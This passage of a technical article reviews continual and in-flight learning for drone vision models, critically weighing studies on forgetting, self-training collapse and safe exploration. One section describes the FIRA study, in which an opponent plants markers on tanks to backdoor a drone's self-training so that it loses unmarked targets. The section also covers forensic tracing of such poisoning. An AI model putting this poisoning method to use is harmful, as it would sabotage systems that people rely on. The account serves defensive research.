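| 25% | 85.1 (+2.8) | 85.6 (+2.0) | 87.9 (+3.2) |
| 50% | 88.7 (+3.7) | 87.3 (+2.4) | 87.9 (+3.6) |

With a 5 per cent budget, choosing well beat choosing at random by almost 22 points. With a 25 per cent budget, the choice hardly mattered. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and the small-budget results varied a lot between runs. The forgetting figure of −11.7, for example, has a standard deviation of 10.4.

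The budgets also understate the memory needed to select images. To find the old images on which the detector now performs worse, the system must rescore a pool of them, so it has to keep the whole pool. With the team's default settings for one of the methods, a drone would have to store a pool of up to 800 images to select 200 for training.

Nae and colleagues tested the detector trained with a 5 per cent budget in flight, in a different laboratory and outdoors, where it steered a drone to follow vehicles and other drones. The detector had finished training before take-off, and they give no success rate for these flights. In scenes with both people and drones, the network focused on the people, the last class it had learned, and located the drones less accurately. A Raspberry Pi 5 took 207 milliseconds to process each image, so it handled fewer than five images a second, and training on the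 same computer would be slower.

### How an average hides a lost skill

In the indoor study, later training raised scores on earlier classes by about 3 points at the larger budgets. That figure is a mean, and a mean can rise while one skill collapses. Suppose an update improves nine classes of a ten-class detector by 4 points each and lowers its score on power lines by 35. The change in the mean is

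(9 × 4 − 35) ÷ 10 = +0.1

The detector's mean score has risen slightly, but if it used to find 90 per cent of power lines, it now finds 55 per cent. An engineer who looks only at the mean would miss this drop, which puts a drone flying near power lines in far more danger.

The distortion is larger when the average gives equal weight to each object rather than each class. If power lines make up 1 per cent of the objects in the test images, the same update appears to improve accuracy by 3.6 points. The rarest objects have the least influence on such a score, even when missing one would destroy the aircraft. Tests before an update's release therefore have to check each class's score separately.

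### Copying the old model's outputs

Distillation protects old skills without storing old images. The system freezes a copy of the old model, called the teacher, before training begins. It then runs both models on each new image and penalises the new one for departing from the teacher's output:

total loss = loss on new labels + k × difference from the teacher's output

The weakness is that the new model is compared with the teacher only on the new images. If none of them contains a power line, the comparison gives little information about how to recognise one, and the new model can lose that skill even if its outputs match the teacher's on every new image.

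A language model can generate its own examples to replay during training, so it doesn't need stored data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this eliminated forgetting in a small experiment. In more realistic tests, training the new model to match the old model's outputs worked best, whether the replayed text was real or generated. Forgetting also depended on model size, the amount of data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. An object detector outputs boxes, not images, so a drone would need a separate image generator to create its own replay examples.

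Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, tried distillation on a thermal-camera drone detector. They trained it on three public datasets in turn. Most drones in the first dataset are between 32 and 64 pixels across. The second has a mix of sizes, while in the third, 88 per cent of the drones have an area below 16 by 16 pixels and none are large.

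The team used distillation when training on the second dataset and no protection against forgetting when training on the third. After each stage, they retested the detector on the first dataset and scored it from 0 to 1.

| Target size in the first dataset | After first dataset | After second, with distillation | After third, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Small | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.060 |
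| Normal | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.079 |
| Large | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.000 |
| All | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.068 |

The detector kept 95 per cent of its score on the first dataset through the second stage. The team ran that stage three times with similar results, but always with distillation, so the experiment doesn't show how much distillation helped. The third stage then cut the score from 0.640 to 0.068. The detector also learned little from the third dataset, where its best score was 0.083, reached on the fourth pass through the data. By the nineteenth pass, its score on the first dataset had fallen further, to 0.017.

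### Did the change in size cause the collapse?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the change in target size caused the forgetting. With no large drones in the third dataset, no gradient reinforced the ability to detect them, while strong gradients from tiny drones changed the parts of the network used to detect drones of every size. The model did lose large targets first, with a score close to zero after one pass, when its score for normal targets was still 0.251.

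The speed of the collapse supports this explanation better than the table does. Scores for small and normal targets also fell by about 90 per cent, although small drones make up 12 per cent of the third dataset. The third stage also differed from the second in its learning rate and the number of images per training step, and it had no distillation. The change in size probably contributed, but the experiment cannot show how much.

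The team also found that the weights changed direction less in the third stage than in the second, although the forgetting was about 17 times greater. They take this as evidence against simple overwriting, but the evidence is weak because a small change to sensitive weights can do great damage. Their finding about the network's normalisation statistics, the running averages it uses to rescale signals between layers, is more useful. Relative to their size, these averages moved about twice as far as the weights. New images change them directly, without any gradient, so a remedy that only restrains the weights doesn't protect the averages.

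Replay recovered much of the loss. The team stored 300 images from the first dataset, 75 of each target size, and mixed in one for every four new images. When the stored images were chosen at random within each size, the model scored 0.451 on the first dataset, compared with 0.068 without replay. Choosing the most typical images of each size gave 0.362, so the benefit appears to come from covering every size. Both versions scored 0.064 on the third dataset, compared with 0.083 without replay. Each result comes from a single short run.

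None of this training was close to what a drone could do in flight. The whole study took about 100 hours on supercomputer nodes with four graphics processors each.

### When replay makes forgetting worse

Replay needs to cover every kind of old example because protecting one old skill can make the model forget more of another. This can happen in an invented model with three weights, all starting at zero. The model's output is the first weight for old example A, the second weight for old example B, and the sum of all three weights for a new example. The correct output is 0 for both old examples and 1 for the new one.

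| Training data | Final weights | Squared error on A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| New example only | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.22 |
| New example and A | 0, ½, ½ | 0.25 |
| New example, A and B | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Replaying A holds the first weight at zero, so the other two have to move further. This adds more error on B than it removes on A, so total forgetting rises. Replaying both examples forces the whole change onto the third weight, which neither old skill uses.

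Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Mahdaviyeh and colleagues that replay can increase forgetting in linear models with more weights than they need. How often this happens in real detectors is less clear. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that most theory of forgetting covers only linear regression, which is far simpler than a deep network. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024), which also studies linear models, observes that most successful methods for deep networks benefit from replay. The results of both drone-related image studies are consistent with this. The 2025 proof therefore justifies checking the skills that the stored images leave out, but not giving up replay.

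### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, keeps no old images and needs no teacher. Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed it to slow learning on the weights that matter most to the old task:

total loss = new loss + ½ k Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of weight i, and wᵢ* is its value when training on the old task ended. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and Fᵢ sets the spring's stiffness. In the shuffled-digit experiment, using the same stiffness for every weight reduced forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task.

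Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. The system estimates it by running the old model on the old data before discarding it. For each example, the system measures how sharply the logarithm of the correct answer's probability changes with the weight, then squares the result and averages over the examples. Near the end of training, this average approximates the curvature of the old loss, which is how steeply the loss climbs as the weight moves away from its old value.

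A case with one weight shows the effect. The old task wants the weight at 0 and the new task wants it at 1:

total loss = ½(w − 1)² + ½kFw²

The minimum is where the slope, (w − 1) + kFw, equals zero, which gives

w = 1 ÷ (1 + kF)

When k is 4 and F is 1, the weight settles at 0.2, close to its old value. If the system wrongly estimates F as 0.01, the weight moves to 0.96. This raises the true old loss, ½w², from 0.02 to 0.46, and the old skill is largely lost. The calculated penalty is still almost zero because it uses the same wrong F.

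*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that F, the estimate of a weight's importance, shrinks when the old model is confident and correct. In the final layer, F is proportional to (p − 1)² for the correct class, where p is the probability the model gives to that class. This factor is 0.09 at p = 0.7 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99, which is 900 times smaller. Raising k, the overall strength of the penalty, would compensate if every F shrank equally. But when uncertain images dominate the estimate, the weights behind the most reliable detections still get the least protection.

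The correction reverses the sign of the model's raw scores while computing F, so a confident correct answer produces a large value. In one test, an image classifier learned 50 classes, then another 50 in five groups of ten. Its final accuracy was 11.4 per cent with ordinary EWC and 66.2 per cent with the correction. When the same 100 classes arrived in 20 equal groups, the figures were 5.3 and 17.2 per cent, so even the corrected version lost most of what it had learned.

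Engineers also calculate F in different ways. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the original EWC paper doesn't explain how to calculate it, and the most common method in continual learning is a crude approximation. Two teams that both report using EWC may therefore be protecting different weights.

EWC's early successes were on easier problems. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the shuffled-digit test and found that EWC forgot much less than ordinary training but learned new tasks slightly less well. In that test the classes stay the same and only the images' appearance changes. Liu and Chang's classifier has to add new classes, which is closer to teaching a drone's detector to recognise a new vehicle.

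### Room for old and new skills

Engineers call the conflict between keeping old skills and learning new ones the stability–plasticity trade-off. In the one-weight case, raising kF from 4 to 9 cuts the weight's movement from 0.2 to 0.1. This protects the old skill better, but the weight makes only a tenth of the change required for the new task.

Each further task tightens the limit. If the best value of the weight is 0 for every old task, and each task adds 1 to kF, the weight moves halfway to its new target after one old task but only an eleventh of the way after ten. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar result for whole networks. With EWC and a fixed number of weights, the share of new information that the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. Adding weights eases this limit but leaves a larger network to run.

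The remedies also need different amounts of memory. For the 10.7-megabyte detector on Scaleout's drone, distillation needs a second copy of the model, which must also run on every training image. EWC needs the old value and the F of each weight, or about 21 megabytes at the same precision, and engineers can keep this from growing with each task by merging the penalties. Replay needs more space for each additional task it covers. A sample of 720 colour images, which is 5 per cent of the indoor video set, takes up about 0.9 gigabytes uncompressed at the 640-by-640 size the detector uses.

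For a detector this small, the extra training is probably a larger obstacle than storage. A drone's computer has little power to spare, while compressed images would fit easily on a memory card. A ground node has more power and can hold a larger and more varied set of old images.

### Forgetting in a federated fleet

A shared model can forget even when each client still has its old data. If the only ground node with snow images loses its connection, later training rounds include no gradients from those images. The aggregator cannot replay the images because, under federated learning, the node never sent them.

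Lai (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Continual Federated Learning for Agentic Multi-UAV Edge Networks*, studies drones that serve as flying base stations, providing wireless coverage to people on the ground. After adapting to the countryside, these drones can forget where to hover in a crowded city to limit interference. To counter this, Lai proposes that the server store old gradients.

At the end of each task, the server saves a gradient for that task. In later rounds it takes the dot product of the saved gradient with the clients' combined gradient. If the result is negative, it removes the conflicting part before updating the model:

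corrected gradient = new − [(new · old) ÷ (old · old)] × old

In the earlier two-weight example, this changes the new gradient from (−1, 1) to (0.2, 0.4). A step of 0.1 now leaves the old loss unchanged to a first approximation, but it lowers the new loss by 0.02 instead of 0.2, so learning is ten times slower in this case.

The saved gradient may also be a poor guide to which changes would be harmful. After successful training, the old loss is near its minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so the gradient's direction carries little information. The curvature of the loss matters more there, and EWC tries to estimate it.

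Lai tested the method only in simulation, with four drones serving an area of 2 by 2 kilometres and ten runs per setting. The users' locations shifted from an urban pattern to a suburban and then a rural one. With 100 users, more than 95 per cent kept a connection of at least 1 megabit per second through the changes. EWC helped only a little on some measures, and stronger penalties slowed adaptation. With 40 to 120 users, the full system performed about as well at the end as it had in the initial urban setting. With 140 users, total capacity ended about 12.9 megabits per second lower. Lai attributes this drop to the correction leaving too little freedom to adapt.

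Without the gradient correction, capacity rose with 140 users, and performance improved in places with 60. Lai attributes these gains to uncontrolled drift in the weights. But by the paper's own measure, a system that performs better after the full sequence has not forgotten much, so the simulations are only weak evidence that the correction itself prevents forgetting.

Another part of the design could make a fleet forget rare conditions faster. The server weights each client by how closely its gradient aligns with the average, with a minimum weight of 0.01. If two city nodes each have a similarity of about 0.9 and a snow node's gradient points the opposite way, the snow node gets about half of 1 per cent of the total weight. Under ordinary federated averaging with equal amounts of data, it would get a third.

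## Training on unlabelled flight data

Replay, distillation and EWC all assume that the new images come with correct labels. No one can supply labels in flight, so the drone has to derive its training signal from its own outputs, its other sensors or its movement. Test-time adaptation means training a model on the same unlabelled data that it is processing for its task. This can raise accuracy considerably, but the drone cannot distinguish a wrong training signal from a right one, so the updated model may repeat a mistake with more confidence.

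### Substitutes for a label

Suppose a detector trains on its own outputs, called pseudo-labels, and mistakes a shed for a lorry. Training on that label raises the lorry score of similar objects, so the next batch contains more sheds labelled as lorries. A common safeguard is to accept only labels above a confidence threshold, such as 0.9. But confidence measures how much higher the model scores one answer than the others, and training on a wrong label widens that gap. A shed that scored 0.85 before the update may score 0.95 after it and pass the threshold.

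Other methods skip the label and simply train the model to be more confident. They lower the entropy of its output:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the classes, and p is the probability the model gives to each. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The formula does not include the true class, so if the model gave 0.6 to the wrong class, training pushes it further towards that class. A model can reach the lowest possible entropy, zero, by giving every image the same class with complete certainty.

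A second sensor is a safer source of labels than the model's own predictions, because its errors don't depend on the model's. For example, a distance sensor can label which camera images show a clear path. The sensor's errors tend to repeat rather than grow. If its beam passes through a window, the model learns to treat windows as open space, and each later window reinforces that error. The error rate rises only if the model then steers the drone towards more windows.

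The drone's own movement gives a further check. If the drone flies half a metre to the right, a stationary person should appear half a metre further to the left. Training can penalise the model when its estimates of the person's position before and after the move don't differ by the measured amount. The check fails if the person walks, and it misses constant errors. For example, a model that places everyone a metre too far away passes as long as the drone doesn't turn, because the error cancels when the two estimates are compared.

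### Ten per cent wrong labels, six rounds

How fast errors grow depends on whether they resemble each other. In an invented example, a detector mislabels 10 per cent of its images and trains on all of its own labels. If the mistakes look alike, as the sheds do, the new model might repeat them all and make three new ones for every ten it repeats. The error rate would then grow by a factor of 1.3 each round. If the mistakes are scattered, the correct labels on similar images outweigh some of them, and the new model might repeat only seven in ten.

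| Round | Wrong labels, similar mistakes | Wrong labels, scattered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 37.1% | 1.7% |

Self-training can therefore improve a model or degrade it. The drone can't detect which is happening, because measuring the error rate requires true labels, which it doesn't have.

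A confidence threshold helps at first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are labelled wrongly, and the threshold discards 80 per cent of the wrong labels and 30 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 20 wrong labels and 630 right ones, so the error rate in the training data falls from 10 to 3.1 per cent. But if later training makes the model as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, the threshold discards the same share of both and no longer lowers the error rate. The images it discards are also likely to be the unfamiliar ones, which are the reason for adapting the model.

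### Collapse during long adaptation

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, studied the effects of continuing this training for a long time. Their image classifier processed a long stream of ordinary photographs, not drone footage. The photographs were degraded, and the kind of degradation changed gradually. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at three levels of difficulty. Random guessing among the roughly 1,000 classes would be correct about 0.1 per cent of the time.

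| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Adaptation (ETA), no resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with full resets at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with adaptive resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

ETA trains a model by lowering the entropy of its predictions. On the easy stream it beat the fixed model by 9 points, but on the hard one it did worse than the fixed model. Lim and Hwang's team tracked ten of the classes during the hard stream, where every class was equally common. The adapting model predicted them at first, then abruptly stopped predicting any of them. Researchers call this model collapse, meaning the model assigns nearly every image to a few classes.

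ETA already includes a form of confidence threshold, since it trains only on images that give low-entropy outputs. The threshold evidently didn't prevent the collapse, although the study doesn't measure how much worse ETA would be without it. Adding a penalty similar to EWC's raised accuracy from 19.0 to 39.2 per cent on the medium stream, but only from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent on the hard stream.

Resets recovered far more. A full reset restores all the original weights, which erases the accumulated errors along with anything useful the model has learned, so accuracy drops sharply after each one. The adaptive version tries to reset only when necessary:

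1. It averages the model's raw scores over a batch of images and converts them to probabilities.
2. It measures how concentrated these probabilities are on a few classes.
3. It compares the result with a running average of earlier batches. If the concentration is higher than that average, it triggers a reset.
4. It restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels begins. The larger the excess, the more layers it restores.

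When a drone flies over a car park, its model should predict mostly cars, which this method could wrongly flag as collapse. Lim and colleagues argue that unnecessary resets do little harm, and in one test more frequent resets improved accuracy. The running average also rises when the data stay one-sided. Neither result covers the risk that an aircraft's behaviour could change abruptly after a reset.

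The adaptive method still got more than four out of five images wrong on the hard stream, and its settings had been chosen using a small part of that benchmark. A vision transformer, a different type of network, scored 14.8 per cent on the same stream with fixed weights and only 1.2 per cent with ETA. Full resets at fixed intervals raised the ETA score to 23.3 per cent, and adaptive resets raised it to 24.5 per cent. For this better network, using resets mattered much more than how they were timed. Accuracy also fell as batches shrank from 128 images to 16, which is a problem for a drone with little memory.

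### Self-training on a palm-sized drone

Self-training has worked on a much narrower task. *Training on the Fly* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2024) used the Crazyflie, a drone about 10 centimetres across that weighs less than 50 grams. A network with about 304,000 weights estimates from camera images where a person is and which way they are facing, and a controller keeps the drone in front of them. The team had trained the network in simulation, so it performed poorly on real people in an unfamiliar room.

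The training signal was consistency with the drone's own movement. When used alone, this signal led the model to give the same answer for every image, because the drone didn't know how the person was moving and the method assumed that they stood still. Adding known positions for 32 of the 512 training images prevented this. In the field, a person can provide these positions by standing at an agreed spot while the drone moves around them.

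With this signal, retraining the whole network cut its mean error on recorded flights from 0.61 to 0.43, on a scale that counts a metre and a radian equally. Training on true labels for every image gave an error of 0.27. Retraining only the last layer, which holds 2.5 per cent of the weights, gave 0.47. This needs far less computation and memory, because the other layers are frozen and process each image only once, and the drone stores their compact output instead of the image.

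The team then flew 31 tests, three with each of ten models and one using the person's true position from a motion-capture system. The drone's task was to stay in front of the person as they walked a set path.

| Model | Path completed | Mean horizontal error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained earlier on real images | 0% | 2.68 m |
| Trained earlier in simulation | 91% | 1.05 m |
| Simulation model, whole network self-trained | 92% | 1.03 m |
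| Simulation model, last layer self-trained | 100% | 0.78 m |
| Simulation model, whole network retrained on true labels | 100% | 0.70 m |
| True position from motion capture | 100% | 0.18 m |

Self-training the last layer reduced the horizontal error by 26 per cent compared with the simulation model. Self-training the whole network barely changed this error, although that version had done better on recorded images. The ranking is uncertain because each model had three flights, and some ended early. The drone's error in facing the person did not improve.

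Training the last layer takes about 1 megabyte of memory. On the GAP9, a low-power chip, five passes over the 512 images took 785 milliseconds at 19 milliwatts, or 511 milliseconds at 38 milliwatts. The paper's conclusion pairs 19 milliwatts with 511 milliseconds, but these figures come from different settings. *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors* (Cereda, Rusci and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that retraining a different small set of weights took 22 seconds. It also found that collecting images over a longer flight helped more than taking them more often, presumably because consecutive frames look almost the same.

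These figures show that the chip can do the training and that the resulting models fly better. In the flight tests, however, the drones used an older chip, the GAP8, and ran models that had already been trained. The team measured the computing resources needed for training separately. Cereda and colleagues mention landing the drone to retrain it, in which case the update would happen between flights, on the drone itself.

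### Longer training and learning in the air

Some members of the same group later used a second sensor to supply the labels. In *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (Nadalini, Rusci and colleagues, 2025), a small model learned to estimate depth from camera images, using labels from a sensor that measures distance at only 8 by 8 points. The sensor draws about 300 milliwatts, so it runs only when the device enters a new place and needs training data. Training on 3,000 images cut the typical depth error from 4.9 metres to 0.6 metres and needed 1.2 megabytes of memory. The sensor's range is 4 metres, so it cannot directly correct the model's estimates of anything further away.

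Collecting the images and training took 17.8 minutes, whereas a Crazyflie can fly for at most seven minutes. The energy used, about 205 joules, is roughly 4 per cent of its battery's capacity, so a drone could land, train and take off again. Nadalini and colleagues tested the hardware as a sensing device that can be mounted on a drone, and do not report any flights with the retrained model.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology changed a vision model's weights in flight. The 800-gram quadrotor in *On-Device Self-Supervised Learning of Low-Latency Monocular Depth from Only Events* (Hagenaars, Wu and colleagues, 2024) carries an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel rather than whole images. The model estimates the depth of the scene and the drone's movement. If both estimates are right, using them to shift the recorded changes lines those changes up into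 sharp edges, so training adjusts the weights to increase sharpness. All computing ran on board about 30 times a second and used around 9 watts. The team reports better depth estimates and more successful obstacle avoidance than with earlier training alone.

The learned model in this experiment controlled only the drone's turning. A separate optical sensor and rangefinder kept the flight stable, so a bad update could send the drone towards an obstacle but not destabilise it. The method assumes a static scene. A passing car shifts the edges in ways that the drone's own movement doesn't cause, so training may teach the model incorrect depths.

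### Planting errors in the scene

An opponent can poison self-training by changing what the drone sees. This needs no access to the drone's software or radio, whereas poisoning through shared updates requires control of a client. *FIRA*, a Georgia Tech paper by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes a drone that follows enemy tanks and keeps training on its own detections. The enemy puts a distinctive marker on the tanks. Each correct detection then teaches the model to associate the marker with tanks, and the model gradually comes to rely on the marker. When a tank appears without it, the drone loses its target and hovers, which makes the drone easy to capture or shoot down.

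The team simulated attacks on four missions, using a model that trained on 32 new frames at a time. The marker made the model give the wrong answer, so this was a backdoor in the usual sense. The table shows the poisoned models on one version of the PX4 autopilot.

| Mission | Accuracy without the marker, before and after poisoning | Attack success with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 98.8% → 83.9% | 82.0% |
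| Obstacle avoidance | 98.4% → 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Recognising a location | 99.1% → 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Target following | 100% → 100% | 95.9% |

The poisoned target-following model still scored 100 per cent on ordinary test images, so a test without the marker would have missed the poisoning. The obstacle model was trained on labels from a distance sensor, which a visual marker cannot fool. The attack still worked because the attacker arranged the scene so that the sensor correctly measured a clear path while the camera recorded the marker. The two readings were of different things but were paired in training as if they matched.

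### Tracing a crash back to the model

After a crash in hostile territory, investigators may have only the model from take-off, before it was poisoned. FIRA is designed to give them a partial copy of the model as updated during the flight. Its threat model assumes that the drone is lost and that the attacker can manipulate anything the drone senses, including satellite signals, but cannot run code on the drone, break into the ground station or jam the radio link.

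The method works in stages:

1. Before the flight, software analyses the autopilot's compiled code and builds a causal graph, a map of which components send data to which. One PX4 version had 413 components. The software adds the learned model to the map and ranks groups of its neurons by how much they contribute to each output class.
2. During the flight, the drone sends a log of messages between components, along with the updated weights of the highest-ranked groups. The number of groups depends on the available bandwidth.
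3. After a crash, investigators find the first abnormal motor command and trace the messages backwards through the graph. The trail might run from the motors through the attitude controller to the target-following model and the camera.
4. If the model is on that trail, they copy the received weights into the version on the ground and scan the result for a backdoor with an existing tool.

Huang and colleagues say that 5 per cent of the neuron groups were enough to detect poisoning. In their case study they give 50 groups out of 960, which matches that figure, but in their results they list 70 for the same case, or 7 per cent. They also report that sending 70 groups over a link of 0.1 megabits per second took 1.8 seconds. Those groups contain about 100,000 four-byte weights, which would take 32 seconds to send at that speed unless the drone sends only some of them. If the transfer is slow,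 the last update before a crash may never arrive.

### What counted as a correct attribution

FIRA correctly attributed 46 of 48 simulated crashes, or 95.8 per cent. An attribution counted as correct if the model appeared on the causal trail and the scan identified the class confusion that caused the crash. The cases combine four autopilot versions, four missions and three bandwidths, so many are close variants of each other.

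The scan could also flag classes other than the one in the observed error. In one landing case, the model had misclassified an image with no landing pad as class 4, and FIRA flagged classes 1 to 7. Seven classes chosen at random from the nine possible wrong answers would have a 78 per cent chance of including class 4. Huang and colleagues say that several classes had been poisoned in the landing mission, so the other flagged classes weren't necessarily false alarms. Across all missions, FIRA found every poisoned class in 35 of the 48 cases.

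In one of the two failures, the drone had too little bandwidth to send the neuron groups that would have revealed the relevant class. In the other, FIRA detected a poisoned target-following model at 0.1 and 0.3 megabits per second but missed it at 0.2. The team thinks the extra groups sent at 0.2 behaved normally and masked the signs of poisoning in the others. Sending more data therefore doesn't always make the scan more reliable.

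A larger problem is that all 48 crashes involved a poisoned model, so a program that always reported a poisoned model would have been right every time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that wind or a drained battery could cause a crash while the model gives correct commands, but they didn't test such a crash. Georgia Tech (2026) nevertheless says in a news item that FIRA "distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical issues" in tests, which the paper's experiments don't support. The *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) compares clean and poisoned landing models, which helps to show that the two can be told apart, but it lists no experiment with a crash that poisoning didn't cause.

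FIRA's usefulness could depend on the missing false-alarm rate. Suppose 5 of 100 crashes result from poisoning, and FIRA detects 95.8 per cent of those but also wrongly attributes a tenth of the other crashes to poisoning. It would then attribute about 14 crashes to poisoning, fewer than 5 of them correctly. The team also did not test FIRA on a model that had gone wrong through its own pseudo-labelling errors, without an attack. A scan for backdoors might well find nothing in such a model, even though in-flight learning had caused the crash.

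All the flights took place in a simulator on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, so the reported lack of extra processor load is weak evidence about the load on a drone's own computer.

### Do drones commonly learn in flight?

FIRA's premise is that drones often update their models during missions. For aircraft in commercial use, Huang and colleagues cite the product pages of Skydio, an American drone maker, and Wing, a delivery company. Company pages are weak evidence for a technical claim, as Scaleout's brochure showed. The paper also cites reviews of deep learning for drones and a 2018 study of drone racing with deep learning, but a drone can use a deep network in flight without training it there. One source the paper cites for systems that update themselves without supervision is about feedback in radio networks.

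Research on small drones suggests that on-board learning is still uncommon. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review, says that heavy learning is done offline and light inference on board, and presents federated continual learning in swarms as a proposal. Cereda and colleagues described their 2024 work as the first real-world demonstration of on-device learning aboard a nano-drone. In the same year, Hagenaars and colleagues called on-board learning for robots an "unused potential".

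## Trying new actions without crashing

The self-training methods above learn from what a drone records during ordinary flight. Reinforcement learning also requires the drone to try actions whose results it can't predict. The drone acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its controller so that actions with high rewards become more likely. If it never tries a sharper turn, it can't learn whether that turn works. Safe exploration means trying such actions while staying within stated safety limits.

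Reinforcement learning needs many trials, and in flight one bad trial can destroy the aircraft. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) puts the requirement at around a million examples. If one untested action in 10,000 caused a crash, a million untested actions would cause about 100 crashes.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

Gandhi's team at Carnegie Mellon University accepted the crashes and used them as training data. They flew a cheap hobby drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, inside a protective hull that cost little to replace. The drone collected data in 20 indoor environments:

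1. It took off and chose a random direction.
2. It flew straight until it hit something, and its accelerometer recorded the moment of impact.
3. It returned to its starting point and chose another direction, until a collision left it unable to continue.
4. Software labelled the images from early in each run as safe for flying forward and those just before impact as unsafe. It discarded the ones in between.

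In a second stage, the partly trained network steered the drone, so it mostly hit obstacles that the network had failed to recognise. Collecting all the data took about 40 hours of flying, with one collision every 12.5 seconds on average.

The trained network judged from a single image whether the way ahead was clear, and it steered by comparing the left, right and full views. In six test locations, the drone flew an average of 22 to 115 metres before hitting something. Human pilots who saw only the drone's camera image averaged 69 to 120 metres. The network flew farther than the pilots in one narrow hallway, both with and without chairs, but less far everywhere else. After 11,500 crashes, the drone still crashed regularly, and the method was practical only because each crash cost almost nothing.

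The usual alternative is to let the drone crash in a simulator. *SIGN* (2025) allows collisions during simulated training because enforcing safety would greatly hinder exploration in narrow rooms. It adds a safety module for real flights. But a simulator never matches the real aircraft exactly. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a controller trained to copy expert flights stayed safe in 41 per cent of simulated runs but only 25 per cent of runs on a real Crazyflie drone. A second controller learned from flights in which simulated disturbances had pushed the expert towards obstacles, so its training data included recoveries. It stayed safe in 73 per cent of simulated runs and did about as well on the real drone.

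### Why a limit on average cost permits accidents

Constrained reinforcement learning gives unwanted events, such as collisions, a cost that is separate from the reward:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

A common way to train such a controller is to combine the two in one score:

score = reward − λ × (cost − d)

Training raises the penalty weight λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the average is below d. Engineers can therefore set the limit directly instead of guessing how heavily to penalise a collision.

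The weakness is that the limit applies to an average. If each collision counts as 1 and d is 0.01 per flight, a controller that crashes once in 100 flights is within the limit. Over 300 flights, it has a 95 per cent chance of crashing at least once. The limit also applies only to the controller at the end of training. While training is still adjusting λ, the drone can exceed the limit many times, so the method is a poor safeguard for exploration on a real aircraft.

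An average also hides how serious a violation is. Suppose the cost is the distance by which a drone enters a forbidden zone. One controller enters by 1 centimetre on each of 100 flights, and another enters by a full metre on one flight and stays out on the other 99. Both have an average cost of 1 centimetre. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, replace the average with a log-mean-exp, which gives the worst violations more weight:

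(1/k) × ln(mean of exp(k × violation))

With k at 10 per metre, the first controller still scores 0.01 metres, but the second scores 0.54. The team also capped the size of each violation so that extreme values wouldn't destabilise training. Their controller flew on a physical quadrotor without further training, so all the exploration happened in a simulator.

Simulations suggest that cost limits alone are not enough to keep a drone safe. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated quadrotors flew a vertical loop under a ceiling. Controllers trained with penalties or average-cost limits either strayed far from the loop or flew above the ceiling. In another test, with a ceiling and two walls, the paper's own method, which certifies safety separately, stayed within the limits from all 1,000 starting states. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with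 Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) compares three methods on a simulated quadrotor. The best stayed safe in 98 of 100 runs, and the other two in none.

### Testing only settings that are probably safe

When a controller has only a few numbers to tune, the drone can predict whether a setting is safe before trying it. Safe Bayesian optimisation does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the performance of an untested setting and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, tests setting a only if

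μ(a) − β × σ(a) ≥ J_min

Here μ is the predicted performance, σ is its standard deviation, β sets how cautious the drone is, and J_min is the lowest acceptable performance. With β at 2 and J_min at 0, the drone may test a setting with a predicted performance of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, because the lower bound is 0.1. It may not test one with a higher prediction of 0.5 but a standard deviation of 0.3, because the lower bound is −0.1. Each test makes predictions for nearby settings more certain, so the safe region grows outwards from a starting point that engineers already know is safe.

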